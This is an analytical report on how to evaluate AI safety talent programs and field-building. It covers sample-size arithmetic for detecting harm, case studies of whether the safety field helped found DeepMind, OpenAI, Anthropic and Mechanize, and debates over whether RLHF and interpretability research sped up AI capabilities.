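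A less similar comparison group causes much bigger problems, as a survey by Fodor and Tidmarsh shows. They helped organize a 2023 conference in Melbourne for effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to do as much good as possible. They surveyed attendees before the conference and six months later, and did the same with people who had not attended, mostly from the movement's mailing list. They then subtracted the change among non-attendees from the change among attendees. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the groups to start at different levels but assumes that they would have changed by the same amount without the conference.

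The two groups were very different at the start. Attendees had on average 12.9 friends in the movement and had given A$839 to its causes in the past six months, while non-attendees had 4.9 friends and had given A$2,430. About 42% of each group dropped out before the second survey, which left 78 people. On 20 numerical measures, the only significant difference in how the groups changed was in donations, which fell by A$1,263 among non-attendees and hardly changed among attendees. Fodor and Tidmarsh distrust this result because many Australians give just before the tax year ends in June, so the first survey included their yearly donation and the second did not. Most of the difference disappears when the comparison group's few big annual donors are excluded.

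They concluded that the conference had not produced substantial, lasting changes in most people's attitudes or behavior. They deserve credit for publishing this about their own event, but the data can't rule out changes that would matter. A commenter's colleague calculated that with so few people, the study had only about a 23% chance of detecting a shift of 0.2 on the survey's scales, which could mean one person in five moving up a level. Raising that chance to 80% would have taken about 200 people in each group.

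For larger conferences, Fodor and Tidmarsh recommend a lottery among about 60 borderline applicants. A lottery would make the groups comparable, but they would still be too small. If the true rate of some outcome were 60% in one group and 45% in the other, a study with 30 people per group would detect the difference only about 22% of the time.

### Why harm is harder to detect than benefit

The chance that a study detects an effect of a given size, if the effect exists, is its statistical power. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two proportions p₁ and p₂, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

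n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 7.85 comes from combining the usual 5% significance level with 80% power. Suppose a program raises the share of people in safety jobs from 45% to 60%, and the share in capabilities jobs from 3% to 6%. The benefit would take about 170 people per group to detect and the harm about 745.

The harm is a gap of 3 points and the benefit a gap of 15. If nothing else differed, detecting a gap one fifth as large would require 25 times as many people, because the sample size formula squares the gap. But the harm is also rarer, and rare outcomes vary less by chance from one group to the next, so the multiple is only a little over four.

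A cutoff study needs even more people. It fits a line to the outcomes on each side of the cutoff and estimates the gap between the lines at the cutoff, but the end of a line is harder to estimate precisely than an average. If scores are spread evenly on both sides, the study needs four times as many people to be as precise as a comparison of averages.

| Difference to detect | Lottery, people per group | Cutoff study, people per side |
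|---|---|---|
| 60% against 45% in safety jobs | 170 | 680 |
| 10% against 5% in capabilities jobs | 430 | 1,700 |
| 6% against 3% in capabilities jobs | 745 | 3,000 |

If MATS held a lottery for its last 63 places between the 63 applicants who would otherwise get them and the 63 on the waitlist, each cohort would add 63 people to each group. Three cohorts, or one year, would be enough to detect the benefit. Detecting the 3-point harm would take twelve cohorts, or four years, while a cutoff study would take about 16 years to detect the same harm.

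Classification errors make the harm even harder to measure. If the people sorting jobs mistake one safety job in 20 for capabilities work, they will overstate the share of capabilities workers by 3 percentage points in a group with 60% in safety jobs. That error is as large as the true harm. The comparison group has fewer safety jobs to misclassify, so the error there is only about 2 points, and the program will look more harmful than it is.

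A missed harm matters less when the program's benefit is larger. If a program moves 15 extra people in every 100 into safety and 3 into capabilities, its break-even ratio is only 0.2. If it moves nobody into safety, the same 3 people make it harmful on balance. A study big enough to measure only the benefit can therefore still help judge harm, because it shows how much harm the program could do before the harm outweighed the benefit.

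### Combining several programs

Most programs are much smaller than MATS. Thomas-Walters lists ARENA with 30 participants per cohort and LASR Labs with 12 to 16, and neither could detect even a large benefit on its own for years. She therefore recommends a pooled analysis across programs. If programs used a lottery to fill a fifth of the 2,000 to 2,500 places that Żurek estimates for 2026, the admitted and rejected groups would each grow by 400 to 500 people a year. Evaluators could then detect a 3-point rise in capabilities work after less than two years of admissions, plus the time careers take to develop.

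The programs would have to agree on what counts as safety and capabilities work and when to check. They are far from agreeing now. After a recent funding round for career programs, Coefficient Giving reported that the programs applying varied widely in how they monitor outcomes, and Thomas-Walters quotes it as saying it was considering a project on clearer standards. A funder that pays for many of these programs could make shared definitions a condition of its grants. Kairos is building Talent Commons, a database for sharing information about applicants and participants with their consent, which could also show when someone rejected by one program went on to another.

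Evaluators should compare winners and losers within each program before averaging across programs, so that they don't confuse the effect of a program with the kind of people who apply to it. The average can still hide one harmful program among several good ones, so each program should also publish its own result, however imprecise. Reviewers could combine the small trials of prison visits only because the researchers had reported their numbers.

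### Objections from the people who run programs

Kidd makes the most detailed case against randomizing admissions in his replies to Thomas-Walters. He expects artificial general intelligence within a few years and thinks every cohort counts until then. MATS's most important results, such as new organizations and field-defining research, usually appear 6 to 18 months after the program, which he considers a long time to wait.

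Lack of time is a reasonable objection to running a new lottery, but it is not a good reason to avoid studying past applicants. Thomas-Walters answered that a retrospective study would not require MATS to randomize anything or make any cohort worse. There would also be no need to wait for results, since people who applied in 2024 have already had time to find jobs. The urgency also strengthens the case for checking, because a program that does harm has less time to correct it.

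Kidd's other main objection is that mentors choose the fellows. Mentors are volunteers, good mentors are scarcer than good fellows, and MATS cannot make them work with people they don't want. This rules out a lottery over the whole cohort, but MATS could still ask each mentor to name two people they would be equally happy to take for their last place, and then toss a coin to choose between them. If 50 mentors agreed, each cohort would produce 50 well-matched pairs, and no mentor would have to accept someone they hadn't chosen.

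A commenter who supported randomization worried that, with a retrospective study, an organization could analyze its own data privately and publish only if it liked the result. Thomas-Walters recommends that programs publicly post their definitions and planned analysis before anyone sees the data. An organization could still look privately before posting, so announcing the study before anyone has collected information on jobs would be safer.

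Another commenter thought measurement was a waste of money at this stage because the programs work and "certainly aren't hurting anyone". Most programs may well be harmless, but nobody has the data to show it, and Cabot's staff would have been just as confident about theirs.

### The strongest applicants

Several commenters pointed out that a few people may account for most of a program's impact. One commenter, who works with ML4Good, which runs AI safety training courses, estimated that the top three participants in a group of 15 often achieve more than the other twelve combined. A cutoff study compares the 15th-ranked applicant with the 16th, so it doesn't measure the program's effect on the top three.

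Thomas-Walters replied that outstanding applicants are also the most likely to succeed without help, so the program may make more difference to applicants near the admission cutoff. That is plausible for getting a job but less convincing for founding an organization, where meeting the right colleague at the right time may matter more than talent. If Marius Hobbhahn is right that Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, that one case could outweigh many ordinary placements.

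It is also unclear how well programs can predict which applicants will excel. Thomas-Walters cites a senior researcher's ratings of 60 junior researchers. The two who turned out strongest had initially been rated "somewhat above average" and "below average". The ML4Good commenter couldn't recall anyone from the lowest-rated tenth of those admitted ending up in the top tenth. But even if the ratings were worthless, the lowest-rated person in a group of 15 would turn out to be the best only about once in 15 groups, so it would take many groups to learn much from this.

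Results for applicants near the cutoff tell us little about the other fellows. Suppose a fellowship has 100 fellows, and a good study finds that it raises the share in safety jobs by 15 points among the 20 who barely got in, which is 3 more people. Of the other 80, 72 now work in safety. Without the fellowship, anywhere from none to all 80 of them could in principle have done so. The effect on the whole cohort could therefore be anything from 5 fewer people in safety to 75 more. The extremes are absurd, but choosing a figure between them requires judgment about the stronger fellows, because the study has no data on what they would have done without the fellowship.

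The gap matters even more when measuring harm, because companies compete hardest for the people who could speed up AI most. Even if a study finds no increase in capabilities work among applicants near the cutoff, the program could still be sending its best people into that work. As Thomas-Walters says, the estimate is more useful for deciding whether to admit 70 people instead of 60 than for deciding whether the program should exist.

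Programs can get some evidence about stronger applicants without rejecting any of them. Fodor and Tidmarsh contacted people who had been accepted to their conference but did not go, though there were too few to compare separately. A fellowship could track people who accepted a place and then lost it for a reason unrelated to their plans, such as a refused visa. People who declined because they had a better offer would not be a fair comparison.

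### Since the audit

By late November 2026, none of the 17 programs appeared to have published a study with a comparison group. Kidd said MATS was working on a new impact analysis. ML4Good, which was not among the 17, responded to the audit by publishing an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a survey response rate, an estimate for people who did not reply and a full cost per outcome, but no comparison group. ML4Good said it would aim to include one for its next cohort.

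## When a program helps to start an AI company

When evaluators count alumni who work on capabilities, the founder of an AI company counts the same as a junior engineer. But a founder may hire hundreds of people and push competitors to move faster. Founders are also so rare that most evaluations would include none.

### Why averages miss rare harm

In an invented example, one in every 500 people a fellowship trains founds a company that does as much harm as 1,000 safety careers do good. The expected loss is 1,000/500, or two safety careers per trainee. Even if the other 499 all became safety researchers, and none would have done so without the fellowship, the gain would be about one career per trainee, or half the loss.

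An evaluator who followed 100 of these trainees would probably call the fellowship a great success. The chance that none of them becomes a founder is (1 − 1/500)¹⁰⁰, or about 82%. Even if one trainee became a founder and nobody in a comparison group did, the difference would not be statistically significant.

Larger samples help only slowly. If none of n alumni has founded such a company, the highest rate p that still fits the data is the one at which there would be only a 5% chance of finding none:

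(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

For small p the solution is close to 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. A program with 600 alumni and no such founder could therefore have a true rate of up to 0.5%. With the harm assumed above, that rate would mean a loss of five careers per trainee. To rule out a loss of more than a tenth of a career per trainee, the program would need 30,000 alumni and no such founder, but the whole field had about 1,100 workers in 2025.

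Even 3/n is optimistic, because the rule assumes that every alumnus has had time to found a company, and recent graduates have not. It also assumes that alumni act independently, but people often start companies with their colleagues.

Finding one founder among a program's alumni is also weak evidence of how often the program leads people to start AI companies. With one founder among 600 alumni, the exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 0.004% to 0.93%, a more than 200-fold range. The founder might also have started the company without the program.

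Rare benefits cause the same problem. If one in 500 alumni founds an organization that does as much good as 1,000 ordinary safety careers, that benefit cancels the harm in the example. Marius Hobbhahn claims a rare benefit of this kind when he says he believes Apollo Research would not exist without MATS. Looking only for harmful companies gives as distorted a picture as advertising only a program's best alumni.

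### How to trace a single case

Evaluators can instead investigate individual companies, much as historians would. They write down each link between the program and the company, ask what would have happened otherwise at that link, and look for evidence that fits one answer better than the other. For a company that met its first investor through a safety organization, the work might look like this:

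| Link | What might have happened otherwise | Evidence that could separate the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Safety writing interests the founder in building AGI | The founder was already interested | Talks, theses or letters from before the contact |
| An event introduces the founder to an investor | They would have met another way | Invitations, emails, mutual friends |
| The investor pays for the first years | Another investor would have paid | Lists of pitches, rejections, rival offers |
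| The company speeds up AI | Others would have made the same advances soon afterwards | Competitors' results and internal plans, with dates |

Evidence is useful to the extent that it is more likely under one answer than under the other. Suppose an evaluator thinks it 50% likely that the company would have failed without its first investor, and then learns that the founder remembers fundraising as very hard. Founders might say this in 90% of cases where the investor was irreplaceable, but also in 60% of cases where someone else would have invested. This multiplies the odds by 90/60, or 1.5, and raises the probability from 50% to 60%. A written offer from a rival investor would be far more informative. If such an offer is ten times as likely when the money was replaceable, finding one lowers the probability from 50% to about 9%.

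The chance that a company would not exist without the program is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the introduction would not have happened without the program, a 60% chance that the investment would not have happened without the introduction, and a 60% chance that the company would not have started without the investment. There is then an 18% chance that the company would not exist without the program. If the company brought powerful AI forward by a year, the program's expected contribution is about two months.

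These numbers are invented too, and a real investigator would have to defend each one. A single chain can also understate a program's role, because the same program may have both inspired the founder and introduced the investor. Adding up the results for several programs can overstate the total. If a company needed both a conference and a grant to exist, crediting each with the whole company would count it twice.

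### DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. The best-known claim that AI safety people helped them comes from Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. On February 3, 2023, Altman posted that the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else" (reproduced in the newsletter Smoking Robot, 2023). According to Altman, Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, helped DeepMind get funding when hardly anyone took AGI seriously, and been critical in the decision to start OpenAI.

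Altman had a reason to exaggerate. Smoking Robot presents the post as a retort to Yudkowsky, who had more or less blamed Altman and other AI leaders for the coming end of humanity. Altman is also a much better witness to the founding of OpenAI, which he co-founded, than to the funding of DeepMind, which he had no part in founding and whose funding he must have heard about from others.

DeepMind's first major investor was Peter Thiel, who had donated to the Singularity Institute. Yudkowsky had co-founded the institute in 2000 to speed up the creation of advanced AI, and it turned to studying the dangers some years later. By some accounts, Hassabis met Thiel through one of the institute's events. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion* (2023) reports that he pitched Thiel at a party in Thiel's home. Hassabis had planned to interest Thiel by talking about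 chess, and explained that the best players understand the different strengths of the bishop and the knight, which have the same value. Someone who prepares that carefully would probably have looked for another way to reach Thiel without the party. Old emails might show whether there was one.

It is harder to say whether Thiel's money was replaceable. According to *Why almost every investor passed on DeepMind* (Tremendous, 2026), written by an angel investor, Hassabis approached many investors and almost all of them refused. Hassabis later recalled that finding the initial funding was "very hard". That is weak evidence by itself, because successful founders like to talk about their early rejections. The likely reasons for the refusals are more informative. As Tremendous points out, DeepMind had no product, so an ordinary investor had good reason to refuse. DeepMind needed someone who already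 took AGI seriously, and in 2010 few people outside the Singularity Institute's circles did.

Accounts of how the AI safety field funded DeepMind often name Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major donor to AI safety, alongside Thiel. Tallinn has corrected these accounts, pointing out that his fund joined only the second and third investment rounds and ended up with about 1% of the company. DeepMind already existed, so his money can't have been necessary to start it, though it may have helped the company grow or reassured other investors.

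So the field probably made it easier to start DeepMind, and may have been necessary for it. The AI boom would almost certainly have begun without DeepMind, because the breakthrough that convinced many researchers of the power of neural networks came from a University of Toronto team in 2012, and Google already had its own neural network group. DeepMind may still have sped up the boom by making AGI a respectable goal and worrying its rivals.

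### OpenAI and Anthropic

Altman's first-hand remark that Yudkowsky was "critical" in the decision to start OpenAI is good evidence that Yudkowsky's ideas played some part in its founding in 2015. But "critical" is vague, and could mean that OpenAI would not have been founded without him or only that the founders discussed his arguments at length. To settle which, Altman would have to say what he would have done if he had never read them.

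The founders had other motives as well. The blog Astral Codex Ten notes that Altman has worried about rich people using AI to replace all labor and keeping the gains for themselves. OpenAI began as a nonprofit with protections against this, and the blog suggests that Altman may therefore have preferred it to DeepMind, though this is an outsider's guess. If it is right, part of the motive was a fear of concentrated power, which people can have without any contact with AI safety. The cases of DeepMind and OpenAI would also be connected. If OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, whoever helped DeepMind to start bears some responsibility for both.

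Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, more than a year after OpenAI began. This grant is the clearest financial link between OpenAI and the AI safety field. It came too late to explain the founding, but it could have made OpenAI grow faster. To find out, an evaluator would need OpenAI's budgets from the time and would have to ask which researchers it could not have hired without the money.

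Even if the field was essential to OpenAI, other companies might have built similar models soon afterwards. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind OpenAI's GPT models, in 2017. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) estimates from the chipmaker Nvidia's revenue that enough computing power to train a model like GPT-4 first existed around 2020. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and the paper concludes that inventions follow quickly once the ingredients are available. However, it took two years with OpenAI competing. Without OpenAI it might have taken three years or six, and we can't tell which from the estimate. Nvidia's revenue also depends on how many chips AI companies want to buy, so OpenAI may have affected the supply of computing power as well.

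Google's internal plans from before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 would be better evidence. If Google was about to release something similar, OpenAI made such a product public a few months earlier at most. The difference could have been much larger if Google had a similar model but didn't intend to release it.

Anthropic's link to the field is more direct. Astral Codex Ten describes its founders as OpenAI safety researchers who left to create what they billed as an even more safety-conscious alternative. Tallinn led its first funding round in 2021. Anthropic would probably not exist without the AI safety field, since safety was the stated reason for starting it.

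Not all of Anthropic's work counts as additional AI progress. Its founders already worked at a leading AI company, and they would probably have gone on building or studying powerful models there if they had stayed. But founding Anthropic meant that two companies competed where there might have been one. Competition can speed up progress considerably, and an evaluator could look for signs of this by checking whether OpenAI brought releases forward when it expected one from Anthropic. Some people who fear AI would accept the extra speed to have a careful company in the lead.

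### Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil left Epoch AI to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Epoch AI is a research group that studies trends in AI, and much of its money came from Open Philanthropy. Dyos (2025) reported the angry reaction to Mechanize in *A tech founder is getting skewered online*, and wrote that Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch AI in 2022.

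Mechanize sells training environments to the leading AI companies. Each environment simulates a piece of office work, such as adding a feature to a program or finding a bug. A model attempts the task and receives a grade, which the AI company uses as a reward to make the model better at such work. The environments are meant to make models more capable, though Mechanize does not train models itself. SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize’s technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that in August 2026 Google was discussing a $1.5 billion deal to license some of Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff.

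The founders deny that this is harmful. Barnett and colleagues argue that people can do little to change the order in which they discover technologies. Charles Martin Hall and Paul Héroult independently found the same way to make aluminum in 1886, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for nearly identical telephones on the same day. Societies can give up a technology when there is a good substitute, as with nuclear power, but many countries built nuclear weapons because nothing else was as powerful. The founders think machines that replace workers entirely will be far more competitive than tools that assist workers, so somebody will build such machines and the only real choice is whether to speed this up. They also think full automation would be good, because it could bring great wealth and cures that extend billions of lives.

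The argument that full automation is inevitable has a weakness as a reply to critics who worry about speed. If the founders can hasten automation, its timing is not fixed, and these critics care about timing. The examples show that inventors often reach the same result within months or a few years of one another, so someone who thinks two more years of safety research could prevent a disaster can accept them all and still object to Mechanize. The founders' claim that automation is desirable answers this critic better, and it rests on their low estimate of the danger.

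Others also reject the founders' claim of inevitability. Kulveit, in *Jan Kulveit's Shortform*, concedes that humanity is not very coordinated at present, but objects that the founders rule out any chance of improvement. He argues that a civilization that acted deliberately could choose which technologies to develop. Drago, in *Technocalvinism*, argues that people can at least influence which technologies come first. Human cloning is some evidence for this. The founders reply that cloning would take decades to give anyone a competitive advantage, and that it has been possible for only about a generation. This is reasonable, but it leaves them with few cases in which the whole world seriously tried to stop a profitable technology.

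The complaint on behalf of Epoch AI's funders came mainly from members of the effective altruism movement. They said that donors had paid for research on AI trends to make AI safer, and that Mechanize's founders were now using what they had learned to speed up AI development. One critic compared this to a lawyer who builds a reputation at an environmental group and then goes straight to a timber company. Another, more concerned about trust, argued that a forecasting group does better work if it employs people who disagree about AI risk, but that funders will hesitate to support such a group if the skeptics may leave to build AI. Funders could lose trust in this way even if Mechanize never sped up AI development.

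Barnett answered that he had never taken money meant for slowing down AI and used it to speed AI up. He said that Mechanize had separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of the benchmarks, data or tools from his earlier jobs. He also thought it absurd that accepting a salary from a charity should bind an employee to its donors' views forever. A critic pointed out that the word "meaningful" could still allow a lot of use. Nobody in the exchange produced evidence that Mechanize had misused Epoch AI's work, and people can carry general knowledge to a new job without misusing anything.

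An evaluator would begin by asking what the founders would have done without Epoch AI. They had publicly doubted the usual arguments about AI risk for some time, so a safety program probably did not turn them into enthusiasts for fast progress. They might have started an AI company anyway. Epoch AI could still have helped by bringing them together, paying them to study the subject, or giving them an affiliation that AI companies and investors trusted. The investors could say how much that affiliation mattered to them.

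The evaluator would then ask whether AI companies could have bought equally good environments elsewhere. A price of $1.5 billion suggests that Google thought the team hard to replace. But the price reflects the deal's value to Google, which includes keeping talented people away from competitors. If Google hires engineers whom OpenAI would otherwise have hired, Google may gain a lot while AI as a whole progresses at about the same rate.

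An assessment of the harm should also consider Epoch AI's other work. Its director, Jaime Sevilla, who said he had grown more skeptical of AI risk as he learned more, noted that people with very different views rely heavily on its research. *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which AI progress goes badly wrong, relies heavily on that research. The funders may have got most of what they paid for while also helping to start Mechanize.

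### The dispute over the field's total effect

DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic are so large that their effects could outweigh everything else the field has done. A commenter on *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* argued that their foundings were, loosely speaking, a result of field-building on catastrophic risks. The commenter wrote that field-building has "probably been strongly net negative to date" if the foundings count, but that it was not clear they should.

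Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that anyone who counts harms this broadly must count benefits as broadly. The movement has a public record of worrying about AI for a long time and for altruistic reasons, and people now turn to it to understand what is happening. Habryka thought this might have done more good than the acceleration did harm. He found it "pretty plausible", though not obvious, that the total effect was strongly negative.

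Asya Bergal, the Coefficient Giving grantmaker who wrote the post, appears to have written the most favorable reply. Bergal argues that a world without the movement would probably be worse off, because it would face the same dangers with less understanding of them. Bergal doubts that the companies sped up AI enough for their absence to have given society much useful time, and expects any future acceleration to be much smaller than in the past, since so many people and so much money have come into AI from elsewhere. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the safety organization Redwood Research, told Bergal that efforts to get people to think through the arrival of very powerful AI had probably left the world in a much better position.

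A simple model shows what they disagree about. Let b be the amount by which the movement's warnings and research have reduced the probability of a catastrophe, t the number of years by which the movement brought powerful AI forward, and d the amount by which each additional year would have reduced that probability. The movement has done net good if

b > t × d

Suppose, for illustration, that b is 5 percentage points and d is 2. Then the movement did net harm only if it sped up AI by more than two and a half years.

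| View | Who holds it | What it needs to be true about the speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Probably strongly net negative, if the companies count | A commenter on the post | It was large, probably years, and people would have used the extra time well |
| Strongly net negative is plausible but not obvious | Habryka | It could have been large enough to outweigh the movement's credibility and influence |
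| Net positive | Bergal | It was small, or the extra time would have done little to reduce the danger |

The value of d is easy to get wrong because the comparison is with a world in which the movement never existed. An extra year would be worth a lot today, when more than a thousand people work on AI safety, but in that world the extra years might have passed with hardly anyone preparing. This is the best part of Bergal's case, because it means that even a speed-up of several years might have done limited harm.

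Defenders also have to say what would have happened without the movement. If AI would have arrived at nearly the same time without DeepMind and OpenAI, concern about it might have arisen without the movement too. Capable chatbots would have alarmed some scientists and politicians even if nobody had spent the previous 20 years writing about the danger. A defender who argues that others would have built AI anyway, but would not have given the same warnings, needs separate evidence for each claim. There is some reason to believe both, since companies had a strong financial motive to build AI and nobody had a comparable motive to warn about it.

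Nobody has a good estimate of t. A few months would fit the evidence that university and Google researchers were already making the main discoveries. It could be several years if, as some believe, large companies would not have released their models until a newcomer forced them to compete. The range is so wide that confidence in either direction is hard to justify, and Habryka's position seems closest to what the evidence supports.

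Bergal's argument is more convincing about the future. In 2010 Hassabis struggled to find anyone who would pay for AGI research. Money is no longer scarce in AI, so when a safety program's alumni start a company, they are more likely to do something that others would soon have done anyway. But such a company can still become valuable within two years, as Mechanize did. And if the most dangerous systems are close, even a small speed-up could remove a noticeable part of the time left before they arrive.

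Habryka thinks the total matters less than the differences between programs, because some are predictably very good and others predictably very bad. His rough test is where a program sends people. He expects harm from programs that mostly lead people to places where the incentives favor building more powerful AI or gaining personal power, and good from those that put people in positions where their main incentive is to help others understand what is going on. Epoch AI looks good by that test, since its job was to publish accurate information about AI, but three of its staff left to found Mechanize. Habryka allows for exceptions and has said he would be happy to register predictions about whole classes of programs. If he and the funders each wrote down now which programs they expect to produce the next such company, their lists could be checked in a few years.

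## Safety research that also speeds up capabilities

A safety paper funded by a fellowship or grant can speed up AI even if its author never takes a capabilities job. A method for getting models to follow instructions also makes them easier to sell, and an explanation of how a model works can suggest a better design. A test meant for safety research can become a target that developers train models to meet. GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, was created partly for experiments on supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. It is now a common measure of AI ability, and *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses it as one.

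### The early dispute over human feedback

The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare a model's answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Researchers train a second model to predict these choices, then train the first model to produce answers that the second predicts people will prefer. A simpler alternative, supervised fine-tuning, trains the model to imitate examples of good answers.

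Paul Christiano helped develop RLHF at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 and defended the work in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023), two months after the release of ChatGPT. He had always expected simple RLHF to have problems, because people find it hard to judge the consequences of an AI system's actions. But in 2017 most researchers thought that training on expensive human judgments was impractical, so they had little interest in how it might fail. Christiano wanted a working version that would let people study the failures and build better methods on top of it, such as debate, in which AI systems argue in front of a human judge.

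He also thought the harm was small. He argued that imitation worked nearly as well, that RLHF did not yet matter much to companies' income, and that others would have developed it once it did. In a comment on the post, he said that John Schulman's team at OpenAI, which built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good. He also thought that avoiding RLHF might have created an "overhang", a period in which people underestimate AI and then catch up abruptly. In a footnote added later, Christiano "wildly" guessed that his work on RLHF and early language models had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is about four days.

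Oliver Habryka replied under the post that RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and the older GPT-3. He thought ChatGPT had done as much for capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment. Christiano first found this implausible, but accepted it once Habryka said he put total AI investment in 2023 at $200 to $500 billion. Christiano estimated that a 2% to 5% increase in investment might bring AGI forward by one or two weeks, and that cancelling the release of ChatGPT might have delayed AGI by one to four weeks. Habryka thought the extra money was three to five times as harmful as average AI investment because more of it went directly towards AGI, which would raise the estimate of one or two weeks to between three and ten.

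If each extra year lowers the probability of catastrophe by 2 percentage points, the illustrative figure used earlier for the field as a whole, then losing ten weeks would raise it by about 0.4 points and losing four days by about 0.02. RLHF would be worthwhile only if it reduced the danger by more than that. These figures don't include what Habryka saw as a small chance that ChatGPT had made the race between companies much worse.

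The evidence at the time was poor. Christiano thought there was only a modest difference between an OpenAI model that imitated highly rated answers and a later one that used RLHF. But OpenAI may also have changed the training data, and the earlier model already depended on human ratings, so the comparison doesn't measure everything human feedback contributed. Habryka pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which became notorious for hostile answers. He called it "economically unviable" and took this as a sign that companies needed RLHF, but he was relying on an outsider's guess that Microsoft had not used it.

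### The dispute in 2026

Richard Ngo, who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, renewed the criticism in August 2026 in *What just happened?*, with better evidence that RLHF mattered commercially. DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, who had doubted that the method would work, later said that "you needed RLHF to build a real chatbot". Ngo also traces ChatGPT to WebGPT, a model that could browse the internet. A member of the WebGPT team described ChatGPT to him as "WebGPT minus the Web". Several safety researchers had worked on WebGPT in the hope that looking things up would make models more honest.

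Another piece of Ngo's evidence is weaker. OpenAI reported that its raters preferred the answers of a small RLHF model to those of a GPT-3 model more than 100 times its size. Ngo takes the larger model to be one trained on demonstrations, but OpenAI's sentence mentions only GPT-3. If it meant GPT-3 without that training, the result does not show that RLHF works better than training on demonstrations. Beth Barnes, an AI safety researcher, also suggested that the small model had probably learned those particular raters' preferences.

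Ngo is most persuasive on what would have happened otherwise. Safety researchers also led the work on RLHF at DeepMind and Anthropic, and Schulman had co-written a well-known paper on AI safety. So most of the people who would have developed RLHF "anyway" were also in the safety field. Each of them could truthfully say that a colleague elsewhere would have done it, but that does not excuse the field as a whole. Capabilities researchers would surely have tried something similar eventually, though nobody knows how much later.

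Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's work on supervising AI systems whose output people cannot easily check, replied in the comments on Ngo's post. Marks accepts that many of Ngo's examples sped up investment and that the overhang argument looks bad in retrospect. But Marks, like Kidd of MATS, thinks almost any progress on alignment has commercial value, so commercial use alone does not show net harm. Marks also defends starting with RLHF, the simpler method. Marks argues that if researchers had gone straight to debate and it had seemed to work, they could not have told whether the debate helped or only the human ratings. Marks thinks Ngo assumes, without showing it, that the benefits were close to zero.

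The evidence now favors the critics' claim that RLHF helped turn language models into products. It is still unclear whether RLHF did more harm than good, partly because nobody has measured its benefits. Ngo objects mainly that researchers fooled themselves about why they were doing the work. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad.

Much of the argument is now about AI systems that do safety research. In *Did the alignment community underestimate its power*, Ngo lists building them among the field's repeated mistakes, since a system that can do alignment research can probably do capabilities research too. Marks thinks each generation of AI might help make the next one safe. Christiano, who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026, warned in his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* that automated AI research could soon lead to a permanent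 loss of control, and put the risk at 4% over one year and 15% over three. His 2023 defense relied partly on how little safety work happened in a week of 2018, so it doesn't apply to research that speeds up AI today.

### Who cites the papers, and for what

To measure such effects across a program's output, an evaluator could collect every paper that cites the program's papers and record the reason for each citation. A passing mention is weak evidence of such an effect. If researchers say they took a design idea from a safety paper, the evaluator could check whether the resulting system worked and whether leading models use it.

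Interpretability research has influenced the design of new model architectures. Anthropic researchers studied induction heads, the parts of a language model that notice a repeated pattern in a text and continue it. Other researchers drew on this work when they designed H3, an architecture meant to process long texts with less computation, and the team behind its successor, Hyena, thanked interpretability researchers for inspiration. *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* concludes that the two designs would probably not bring powerful AI much closer, because neither seemed likely to become the standard, but it still treats them as a reason to take the downsides of publishing more seriously. Christopher Potts of Stanford cites the same link between induction heads and better architectures in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, but as evidence that interpretability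 is useful.

An acknowledgment does not show that the new design depended on the older paper. The H3 team might have found the same idea by experiment, or added the citation after the design was finished. Dated notebooks and interviews could help settle this, but gathering them takes far more work than counting acknowledgments.

Citation counts are even less informative, because they measure attention and would be the same whether the citing papers made AI safer or more powerful. *Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026), for example, found that papers on the safety of language models had an average of 31 citations if they introduced a benchmark (a standard test) and 48 if they did not. Reading a random sample of the citing papers would not solve this problem. If 3,000 papers cite a program's work and only one leads to an important advance, a sample of 300 has a 10% chance of including it. Evaluators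 should instead start with the methods that leading models use and trace them back to earlier research.

Tracing citations can find some of the harm from safety research but can't rule it out, because companies often don't publish the methods they use. For example, Ngo understands that ChatGPT inherited much of its code from WebGPT, and no citation index would show that link.

### Blind ratings by experts

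Experts could instead judge the papers directly. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) observes that people tend to assume research by safety teams or famous safety researchers is safety research, and that grant applicants have a reason to describe capabilities work as safety work. An evaluator could remove the names and, for comparison, mix a fellowship's papers with papers by applicants who narrowly missed selection. The experts would then estimate how much each paper helps make AI safer and how much it helps make AI more powerful.

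Raters will recognize famous papers, and if they know what happened next, the outcome will seem obvious in hindsight. Programs would do better to collect ratings when a paper comes out and check them three years later. The raters who know most about what helps an AI company usually work at one, so they may have to keep what they know confidential or have a stake in the answer. Experts can also read the same evidence very differently, as Christiano and Habryka did, so a program should publish the spread of ratings as well as the average.

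### Whether safety scores simply rise with ability

Ren and colleagues asked whether models do better on safety benchmarks merely because they are more capable. They gave 26 chat models 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and reading, and put the scores on a common scale. They then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varies most between models. This combination captured about 71% of the variation, and they used it as each model's capabilities score.

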